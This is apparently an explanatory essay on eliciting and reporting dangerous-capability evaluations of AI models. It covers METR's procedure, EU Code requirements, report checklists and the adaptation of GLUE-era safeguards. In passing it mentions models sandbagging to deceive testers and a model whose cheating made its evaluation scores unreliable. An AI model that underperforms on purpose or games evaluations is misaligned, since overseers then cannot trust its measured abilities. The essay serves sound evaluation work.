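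When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment whether the three types of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Some of the same thinking has since appeared in regulation. The European Commission's Code tells developers to give testers enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. METR would call these spurious failures.

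That suggests agreement about the aim, but it doesn't show that the procedure works. A good trial would give two teams the same model. One team would follow the procedure until it was ready to make the declaration, and the other would then try to raise the score further. METR also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model, where the testers know how much ability there is to recover.

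### From a score to a decision

A companion protocol from METR explains how to compare the score with a threshold. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model scores below the threshold. If the 95% confidence interval for the score includes the threshold, the testers must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. They can keep repeating the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold.

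Testers who check after every round and stop at the first favourable result have several chances to get lucky, so METR requires a correction. If they plan to check up to five times, a simple correction is to use a 99% interval each time, which limits the chance of a mistake to at most 1% per check and 5% overall. Repeating the same tasks can't correct for having too few of them. If only one of ten tasks involves breaking encryption, testers will learn very precisely how the model does on that task but little about its skill with encryption.

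METR wanted a score that rises smoothly as models improve, so that testers could express a safety margin in it. It groups tasks into levels, with the tasks at each level taking people about four times as long as those at the level below. The testers average the model's success rate within each level and add up the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and none at the top two. These rates add up to an L of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Suppose the testers think better elicitation would add 20 percentage points at each of the two hardest levels the model can manage. L would then rise to 3.74 and the horizon to about 3 hours, and the testers would compare the adjusted horizon with the threshold.

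The adjustment should also reflect the developer's plans. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the testers have to allow for other people fine-tuning the model. If it plans to train a larger version, they have to estimate how capable that version will be before anyone can test it.

METR offered one deliberately cautious threshold, a horizon of one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled up the model's training fourfold. METR said it couldn't yet defend recommending a higher threshold. It has since measured much longer horizons, though with a different calculation, so the one-hour threshold can't show that today's leading models are safe.

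Cautious thresholds will sometimes flag a harmless model. METR says that a developer whose model crosses one should often pause and build better tests before adding expensive safeguards. It also warns that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants. Independent review would be especially valuable at that point.

After several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded one night that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day.

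### What developers have agreed to do

Besides promising unspecified safety margins, OpenAI provides for two levels of effort in its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company routinely runs "Scalable Evaluations", which take little effort, and less often runs more rigorous "Deep Dives".

This is a sensible way to save money, provided that the cheap tests don't miss the models that need a closer look. Suppose the danger threshold is 20% and the cheap tests may understate a model's score by up to 15 points. OpenAI would need to start a deep dive when a model scores 5% on the cheap tests. If it waited for 20%, a model that could really score 34% might score 19% on the cheap tests and never get a deep dive.

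OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's Code, so they share a set of commitments. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of failing to bring out the model's abilities and of being deceived by the model, for example through sandbagging. It mentions methods such as fine-tuning, rewriting prompts, and changing the computing budget, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. It doesn't set a minimum number of tokens or attempts, which is understandable because any fixed number would soon be out of date. But without one, two companies could make very different efforts and both claim to meet the standard.

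The European Commission's text is more specific about resources and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also be able to see the model's reasoning and internal signals.

The Code allows a shortcut for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already completed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating months of work for a minor update. But newer models often make better use of large token budgets, so a new model might do no better than the old one with a small budget but much better with a large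 one.

Companies can use METR's free template, the *Safety and Security Framework*, which includes sections on rigorous evaluation, safety margins and reassessment after major changes. METR warns that the template has had no legal review for compliance with the Code.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can follow METR's procedure only if they have time to repeat its cycle of running the practice tasks, reading the failures and improving the scaffold. Suppose each cycle takes four working days. A team with 20 working days can complete five cycles, or four if it needs the last few days for the final test. A team with one week can complete only one, and may have to submit its report the day after it identifies the main reason for the model's failures.

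Limited access rules out some methods. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers can still improve the scaffold and raise the token budget, but they can't remove the model's refusals. If they also can't see its reasoning, it is harder to tell whether it misunderstood a task or chose not to do it. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer.

An outside evaluator with less access than an attacker may get a lower score than the attacker would. If the developer publishes that score as independent confirmation of its own low result, readers could trust the result more than they should. The evaluator should say which methods it couldn't use, so that readers don't assume those methods were tried without success.

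Under the European Commission's Code, developers must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless a model qualifies for the shortcut or the developer can't find anyone suitable. A developer that can't find anyone must have searched early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That uncertainty would be a good reason to use a larger safety margin.

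The Code also forbids developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. This protects the evaluators' tasks, since a developer who could read the tasks could train the model on them.

### What a full report contains

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score at a range of token budgets and explaining which attacker or use each choice in the test's design represents. They also want reports to distinguish between solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably and solving them more cheaply. A rise in the score from 10% to 20% could mean a model can carry out new kinds of attack, or only that it fails less often at attacks it could already carry out.

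In biology and chemistry, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its checklist has a heading for elicitation. The standard is meant for situations where several teams, inside and outside the company, are finishing their tests under severe time pressure, and a shared checklist can help them avoid omitting something essential.

Consider an invented example, in which a developer tests Model A on hacking tasks and publishes this result:

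> Model A solved 12% of our hacking tasks. This is below our threshold of 20%, so the model cannot carry out attacks of this kind.

A full report of the same test might contain the following:

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group with $100,000 to spend and no access to the weights |
| Model version and refusals | The final version before release, in helpful-only form; it refused twice, and the testers repeated both attempts |
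| Tools | A command line, Python and the developer's own coding agent; a plain loop scored 9% |
| Limits | 10 million tokens per attempt and no time limit; the model knew its budget |
| Attempts and selection rule | 50 held-out tasks with 10 attempts at each; the score is the share of all 500 attempts that succeeded |
| Uncertainty | 60 successes, with a 95% interval from 6% to 18%; the model solved 14 tasks at least twice |
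| Feedback | The model learned whether it had broken in, as a real attacker would |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 200 solved exercises raised the score on practice tasks by one point |
| Staff effort | Four people for 20 working days; the final week added one point |
| Remaining failures | Of 440 failures, 230 ended at the token limit, 170 involved mistaken reasoning and 40 had other causes |
| Score by budget | 4% with 2.5 million tokens, 8% with 5 million and 12% with 10 million |
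| What would change the conclusion | The developer said in advance that it would treat the model as below the threshold only if the whole interval was below 20% at the largest budget the attacker could afford |

The 12% score is the same, but the full report no longer supports the developer's conclusion. Each doubling of the token budget added four points, and more than half of the failed attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens. If the trend continues, Model A would reach 16% with 20 million tokens and 20% with 40 million. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the criminals could easily afford runs of this size. The curve might flatten before then, but the developer hasn't checked. By its own rule, the developer has to run a larger test or treat the model as above the threshold.

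The selection rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the testers count a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the model scores about 41%. If another model scores 12% from single attempts, a reader comparing the two scores would think the first model was much better, when it might be slightly worse.

Knowing how much effort staff made can also help a reader judge the result. The developer of Model A raised its score by one point in the final week, which suggests that another week of the same work wouldn't have changed it much. If the score had risen by six points instead, the team would have stopped while its work was still producing large gains.

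The last item prevents a developer from deciding what counts as reassuring after seeing the results. Critics can also use it to see what they would need to show. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion about Model A can raise the token budget and see whether the score crosses 20%.

A complete report can still describe poor elicitation. The developer might disclose that two people spent three days on it and tried only one scaffold. Readers would then know that a low score was very weak evidence that the model lacked the capability, which is much better than having to guess.

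### How current reports compare

The most detailed evidence on reporting comes from academic papers. *Frontier Lag* used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that test AI on work in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Where the full text was available, it checked which settings the researchers had disclosed:

| Detail | Share of relevant papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting method | 71.9% |
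| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The share of papers that reported every setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Fields differ in what they leave out. About 28% of medical papers gave the date of the test, compared with 5% of programming papers, but programming papers were more likely to report every setting.

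The omissions matter more when researchers generalise. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than the particular model tested. A typical paper's best model also scored 10.45 points below the strongest one available at the time on an index of model ability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. However, most of the test dates were guesses. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

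The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. Some of the negative findings may still be due to old models, but the audit gives no reason to discount negative papers more than positive ones for using them.

It also illustrates how several weak choices could combine. It starts from a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and estimates the effect of nine successive downgrades to the model's set-up, ending at 9.9%. Only three of the estimated losses rest on direct measurements, and each of those measurements also involved a change of model. The calculation shows that moderate losses can add up, but 9.9% isn't a reliable estimate of what a poor set-up would score.

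Few of these papers tested for dangerous abilities, so the percentages don't describe companies' safety reports. But the audit shows that expert researchers often omit details readers need, even when they have no product to release. It proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and suggests that journals and funders should require researchers to use it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported with the Code's requirements. The practices it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in tests related to weapons of mass destruction, scores based on five attempts per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three company reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. It aims partly to find out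 where more detail would noticeably help readers and which of STREAM's recommendations are hard to follow.

A full report is most useful when a developer claims that a model can't do something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both hacking and biology, so the stronger safeguards apply even if the tests understated what the models can do. It also concludes that none of them reaches High for speeding up AI research. A reader needs to know how hard the testers tried before relying on that second conclusion.

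There was little outside evidence on this point. METR reached a similar judgement about Sol, the strongest of the three, but cheating had made METR's time-horizon estimates too unreliable to support that judgement. OpenAI's conclusion could still be correct, but readers would have more reason to accept it if they could see how the score changed with the budget and how the testers handled cheating.

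### What thorough testing and reporting cost

METR designed its protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. This is a lot for an academic group or a small company, but little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Under METR's generous rule for token budgets, testers should allow at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. If an expert earns $100 an hour, an eight-hour task would have a limit of $1,600 per attempt. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens never cost more than $60, so by this standard even its unusually large budgets were small for the longest tasks. Ten attempts at each of 50 eight-hour tasks would cost $800,000 if every attempt reached METR's limit, though most would end well before that.

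Reading the failures also takes time. Spending ten minutes on each of Model A's 440 failed attempts would take about 73 hours, or nine working days. Another language model could do a first pass, and people could then check a random sample and every case it flagged as doubtful. Testers could also save money by using the full procedure only on models that come near a threshold in cheaper tests.

Giving outsiders more access creates security risks. A helpful-only model is more dangerous than the public version if stolen, because the thief wouldn't have to get past any refusals. The European Commission's Code requires developers to take these risks into account and protect the model during testing, and outside evaluators must have their own security procedures. Evaluators could work on the developer's computers, where they could fine-tune the model and study its internal signals without taking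 a copy of the weights.

Publishing the exact prompts, scaffold and training examples that made a model better at hacking could help attackers, because the same methods would work for them. Most items in Model A's report are much less sensitive, because an attacker learns little from the number of attempts or the causes of failure. Some could still help an attacker, such as the finding that a particular kind of training greatly improved the score.

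*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The Code also lets companies publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, but the EU's AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the tests and their results.

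This arrangement protects dangerous information, but the public has to trust the reviewer. It would help if the reviewer reported whether they had read the failed runs, knew of any easy improvement that the developer hadn't tried, and agreed that the safety margin was large enough. Reporting only that they had seen the evidence would add very little, and none of these further details would help an attacker improve the model.

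## Which safeguards of the GLUE era still apply

Researchers who built or criticised the GLUE-era benchmarks developed several safeguards, nearly all meant to stop scores from coming out too high. But a score that is too low can lead testers to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so they can't adopt every safeguard unchanged. Some still work, some need changing, and a few can hide the ability that a hazard test is meant to detect.

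### Held-out tasks

A team that keeps adjusting a system while looking at the test questions can end up with a system that does well on those questions and little else. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues kept the test answers for four of GLUE's nine tasks private.

People eliciting a dangerous ability can also tune a scaffold too closely to their practice tasks. If they build it around 20 exercises, the model's score on those exercises will overstate what it can do elsewhere. The model can also score too low on other tasks, because a scaffold tuned to websites may handle code-breaking worse than a plain one would. METR's rule of keeping the final tasks separate from the practice tasks is therefore still worth following.

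*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected inference problems from online workers and held out some workers as well as some questions, so nothing those workers wrote appeared in the training data. Three models trained on the collection scored 3 to 5 points lower on the held-out workers' questions than on the whole test set. Models that hadn't trained on the collection showed almost no difference, so the held-out workers' questions weren't harder. The trained models had apparently picked up the habits of particular writers.

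People who write hacking exercises have habits too, such as hiding the flag in the same kind of place. Testers should therefore take practice tasks and final tasks from different writers where they can.

### Independent replication

In the GLUE era, a second team usually hoped to get the same result as the first. Bowman notes that researchers studying models' weaknesses often had reason to choose older models, because they wanted to be sure of reproducing effects others had already observed. This kind of replication catches lucky runs and programming errors.

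Replication is a much weaker safeguard when a hazard test gives a low score. If ten teams had repeated the original InterCode design, all ten would have stopped the model after ten turns. Their agreement would have shown that the score was reproducible, but not that the model was bad at hacking.

A second team should reproduce the original score, to confirm that the set-up works as described, and then spend an agreed amount of time and money trying to raise it. If a skilled team fails, the claim that the model lacks the capability becomes more credible. If the team raises the score, the first team can check the newly solved tasks for cheating and leaked answers.

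### Checks that a task measures the intended skill

Gururangan's classifier, which saw only the second sentence of each pair, is a partial-input baseline. The researcher removes something a system should need to solve the task without shortcuts, then checks whether it still does well. In a hacking test, the tester could describe the exercise to the model but give it no access to the target machine. A model that still produces the flag must have remembered or guessed it.

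A high score on such a check reveals a faulty task, but a task can still be flawed when the score is low. Wang and colleagues trained two of these classifiers, one on SNLI and one on MultiNLI, and ran them on GLUE's hand-written diagnostic questions. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to guessing, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the questions were free of such flaws. But the result shows only that the questions lacked the giveaways found in SNLI and MultiNLI.

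Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found a shortcut that the usual check, testing a classifier on the hypothesis alone, misses. Their classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI in that test. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the questions that had looked hard. For example, adding "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The training data contained similar examples of children smiling at a camera, but the word "camera" alone doesn't rule out crying.

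A test may have a shortcut that researchers looked for and didn't find, just as a model may have an ability that testers tried and failed to elicit.

Testers who claim a model can't do a task also need a check that makes the task easier, such as giving the model the full solution and seeing whether it passes. If it still fails, the problem is probably in the scaffold, the scoring or the task itself. This check should catch an impossible task like the one AISI set by accident, but not a turn limit that is too short for a model working without the solution.

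Tests for dangerous capabilities would also benefit from including some tasks that the model can certainly do. SuperGLUE tests for gender bias with pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. BERT scored high on fairness, giving the same answer to both examples in 97.8% of pairs, but its accuracy was only 51.7%, about the same as always giving one answer. Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score means nothing unless accuracy is high too. Similarly, a model can seem harmless on a hacking test because its tools are broken, and failures on very easy tasks would reveal this.

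Errors in the answer key deserve more attention than they got on leaderboards. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a benchmark should test the full skill, have reliable answers, be large enough to detect differences that matter, and discourage socially biased systems. On the reliability of answers, they cite research that found 20% of the examples in several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous.

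If the answer key to a hazard test question is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. A model that can answer 35% of a set of biology questions will score about 28% if a fifth of the keys are wrong. If the threshold is 30%, those errors alone would let the developer claim that the model was below the threshold.

### Contamination checks

A model usually scores higher when answers have leaked into its training data. This undermines a claim that the model is good at something, but it can strengthen a claim that the model can't do it. If a model has seen solutions to some of the exercises and still scores far below the threshold, it would probably do even worse on new ones.

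Memorising training data can sometimes lower a test score. In one GLUE task, which tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the practice test with a different second sentence and the opposite answer. Wang and colleagues explain that a system that had memorised the training set could therefore score far below chance. Many teams gave up on the task and submitted the most common answer every time. Something similar could happen if testers slightly altered a published hacking exercise and the model submitted the old flag without trying to solve the new version.

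Contamination also causes false alarms and distorts trends. If two models can each solve 10% of a set of exercises without having seen the solutions, but the newer one has memorised solutions to a fifth of the exercises, it will score 28%. A government comparing the scores would conclude that hacking ability had nearly tripled, when it hadn't changed.

Contamination checks should depend on how people will use the score. Suppose a model solves 18 of 60 tasks, and testers suspect that it memorised six of the solutions. It scores 30% with those six tasks and 22% without them. If the score will support a claim that the model lacks a capability, the testers should use 30% unless they have specific evidence of memorisation, such as a long passage copied from a published solution. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any unwelcome success as memorisation. If the testers want to measure a trend across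 models, tasks written after all the models finished training would be better than either figure.

### Human baselines

Wang and colleagues measured human performance on SuperGLUE to confirm that machines still had room to improve. Once machines passed the human score, people cited it as evidence that machines were better than humans. Bowman and Dahl point out one way this comparison is unfair. A person given an ambiguous sentence reports their own reading, while a model can learn from the training data which answer most annotators give, so it can beat every individual annotator without understanding the sentences any better.

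In an uplift study, the human baseline is a comparison group working without the model, and the choice of that group can greatly change the result. If 20% of people with a model complete a task, their success rate is five times that of a group without internet access in which 4% succeed, but only 1.25 times that of a group with internet access in which 16% succeed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the comparison group had internet access, which was sensible because a real novice would have it too.

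A comparison group that is too strong can hide the danger a model adds, although a weak one exaggerates it. If the comparison group uses last year's model, the study measures only the improvement since last year. A developer could truthfully report almost no difference even though both models gave people a lot of help. Anyone relying on an inability claim should check what the comparison group had access to, including other AI models.

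If the people who provide time estimates for hacking tasks are inexperienced, a job that takes an expert two hours might appear to take five, and a model that completes it will seem more capable than it is.

### People searching for failures

By 2019, some researchers were paying people to find questions that current models got wrong, instead of waiting for benchmarks to become too easy. Nie and colleagues gave online workers a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a sentence that a model would mislabel. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then checked that the sentence had the intended label. The team trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

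The test sets contained only sentences that had fooled the model, so BERT, the target in the first round, scored 0% on that round's test, even though it had given the intended label for about 70% of the sentences people wrote to fool it. RoBERTa, a different model trained on the same ordinary inference data, scored 47.6% on the same test.

Bowman calls absolute scores on tests built from a model's mistakes meaningless as measures of ability, since anyone can collect enough mistakes to make a test that the model fails completely. Because people sometimes disagree about the right answer, someone could even build a test on which a careful person would score 0%. Bowman and Dahl add that this method can leave skills the model has already mastered out of the test, and that it rewards new models for making different mistakes rather than fewer.

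*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this approach into a public platform where people tried to fool models at natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The paper argued that a system's worst case matters more than its average case in critical settings. This reasoning also applies to hazard tests, but there the worst case is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task. A model that completes only one of 100 hacking exercises may be dangerous even if it is useless as a product.

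Hazard testers should therefore pay people to get models to succeed. They could give a skilled person a model and a hacking task, let that person change the prompts and tools, and pay a bonus if the model breaks in. Someone else would need to check that the success was genuine, as Nie and colleagues' verifiers did.

The testers would also need to record failed searches. If they kept only the tasks on which someone had found a success, the model would score 100% by design, which would be as uninformative as BERT's score of zero.

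A better measure is how hard people have to work to get the behavior they are looking for. Nie and colleagues reported that workers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and that the time for each verified error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. They took this to mean that the later model was harder to fool. Hazard testers could likewise report how many hours an expert needed to get one successful attack out of a model. If that fell from 40 hours to two, the newer model would be more worrying even if both models had scored zero in an ordinary test.

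Searching for failures is still useful when someone claims a model is dangerous. If a model completes an attack on one network but fails after a trivial change to that network, its ability may be narrower than its score suggests.

### Limits on submissions

SuperGLUE allowed each user two submissions a day and six a month. Wang and colleagues set the limit to stop people from fitting their systems to the private test. Even without seeing the answers, a team could otherwise submit many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score.

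The pronoun task in SuperGLUE has only 146 test questions. If a team submitted 100 versions that would each average 70% in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best would score nearly 80% by luck. The limit of six submissions would reduce that to about 75%, roughly halving the advantage of trying repeatedly.

A similar limit on tries in a hacking test would hide danger. An attacker who gets into a company's network on the 87th try has still succeeded, but a tester who allows six tries may record only failures.

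More tries can still inflate a score when the attacker cannot recognise a success. If a model can keep answering four-option questions until the grader accepts, it will eventually get everything right. For such questions, testers should count only the answer the model finally recommends.

It also makes sense to limit how often a team can adjust its scaffold after seeing the final score. If the team builds 100 scaffolds, runs them all on the held-out tasks and reports the best score, part of that score will be due to luck. The team should choose the scaffold on practice tasks and then give the model as many attempts at the final tasks as the attacker could make.

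### The same protocol for every model

Every system tested on GLUE got the same questions and was scored the same way, but developers could build their systems however they liked. Today's shared protocols often fix the scaffold, tools and token budget as well, as ARC Prize's Standard harness does. Common rules are useful because, as Bowman and Dahl warn, specialists without a trustworthy shared measure can pick test conditions that hide a lack of progress. A developer facing a capability threshold might instead pick conditions that hide an ability.

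A single protocol makes this harder, but it can also lower a model's performance, as the Standard harness did with Astra. To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators should test it with the set-up that works best for that model.

Comparisons between models still need a shared protocol. If one model gets a month of elicitation and another gets a day, the difference in their scores partly measures the staff's effort. McFadyen and colleagues used a shared set-up in their main experiment but caution that comparability doesn't guarantee full elicitation. Testing each model at its best, on the other hand, makes models harder to compare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* acknowledges that a few long runs with human help can't cleanly rank models, because chance differences between runs may be larger than the differences between models.

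An evaluator may therefore need two measurements. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 40%:

| Set-up | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaffold and budget | 20% | 30% |
| Best set-up found for each model | 45% | 35% |

An evaluator who used only the shared set-up would conclude that Y was more capable and that both models were below the threshold, even though X can exceed it. If the evaluator used only the best set-ups, they couldn't tell whether X's lead came from the model or from a more inventive elicitation team.

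Evaluators should require developers to publish both figures, because developers may otherwise leave out an unflattering one. SuperGLUE made users run its gender-bias test before they could see their other test results, but according to Bowman and Dahl, a large majority of papers reporting SuperGLUE test scores left the bias result out.

### Statistics for a threshold

Benchmark designers wanted enough examples to tell two models apart. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand are usually enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about 100 times as many examples.

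Hazard tests often have fewer than 100 tasks, because practice networks and similar exercises are expensive to build. That may be enough, since an inability claim compares a model with a threshold rather than with another model. Testers need to show that the model's true success rate is below the threshold, allowing for luck in which tasks they chose.

Suppose a model solves 12 of 60 tasks and the threshold is 30%. Its score is 20%, which looks comfortably low. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

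(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. With p = 0.2 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. It includes 30%, so the testers can't claim with this confidence that the model is below the threshold. A model whose true rate was exactly 30% would solve 12 or fewer of the 60 tasks about 6% of the time.

If the model instead solved 24 of 120 tasks, its score would still be 20%, but the interval would run from about 14% to 28%, so the claim would pass. Fewer tasks are enough when the score is much lower. A model that solves none of 60 almost certainly has a true rate below 30%, at least with that set-up.

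On a leaderboard, it is reasonable to say that a new system hasn't beaten the old one until the evidence shows that it has. If developers used the same rule for danger, a model would count as safe until the evidence showed that it was above the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, a model that solved 21 of 60 tasks (35%) would pass, because its interval runs from 24% to 48%. Developers would then benefit from running small tests, since wide intervals make it hard to show that a model is above the threshold. Requiring the whole interval to be below the threshold gives them a reason to run larger tests.

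The interval covers only sampling error. If testers ran 6,000 tasks and the model solved 1,200, the interval would shrink to between 19% and 21%. But if the model could have solved 40% with a better scaffold, that interval would be a precise estimate only of how it performs with a poor set-up. Testers should therefore add their safety margin for weak elicitation to the top of the interval. In the 60-task example, a margin of five points would mean comparing about 37% with the threshold, not 32%.

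### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | Original purpose | Use for an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Stop teams from fitting systems to the test | Keep, with different authors for practice and final tasks |
| Independent replication | Catch luck and programming errors | Keep, but have the second team also try to raise the score |
| Partial-input baselines and other task checks | Find shortcuts | Keep, and add easy tasks and runs with the solution supplied |
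| Contamination checks | Find memorised answers | Change: count a success unless there is specific evidence of a leak, and use new tasks for trends |
| Human baselines | Show how far machines were behind people | Change: give the comparison group what a real attacker would have without the model |
| People searching for failures | Find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss | Change: also pay people to find successes, and record their effort |
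| Submission limits | Stop teams from keeping a lucky score | Reverse: allow as many attempts as the attacker could make |
| One protocol for all models | Make rankings fair | Reverse: use the best set-up for each model, with a shared protocol only for comparisons |
| Enough test questions | Tell two models apart | Change: require the whole interval, plus a margin for weak elicitation, to be below the threshold |

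### Would these changes make every model look dangerous?

A critic could object that this advice favours alarming results. A tester who allows unlimited attempts, counts suspected leaks as successes and pays people to find break-ins will eventually get a worrying score from almost any model. If every correction raises the score, no result could show that a model is safe.

The objection would be right if testers used the resulting score to claim that a model is dangerous, but they can reject a claim of inability without proving that the model is dangerous. The two claims need different safeguards because they can be wrong in different ways. Suppose intensive elicitation raises a model's score from 20% to 35%, with a threshold of 30%. The developer can no longer say that the model is below the threshold. Anyone who claims that the model can carry out real attacks still has to rule out cheating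 and leaked solutions, show that the tasks resemble real targets, and get the same result on new tasks.

Bowman took a similar position on language research. He argued that researchers can oppose both hype and exaggerated claims of failure, and that better evaluation should reduce both. He also warned that understating what systems can do might backfire, because a company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't, even when they later warn accurately about its harms. False alarms could damage hazard testers' credibility in the same way, so testers also have reason to check alarming results carefully.

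For some models, a developer will have too much evidence of ability to claim that the model lacks it, but too little to claim that the model is dangerous. The developer may reasonably add safeguards while it investigates, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The developer should describe the safeguards as a precaution, not as a finding that the model is dangerous, and say in advance what evidence would let it remove them. Without that commitment, the critic would have a point, because a precaution that no evidence could end would have the same practical effect as a finding of danger.
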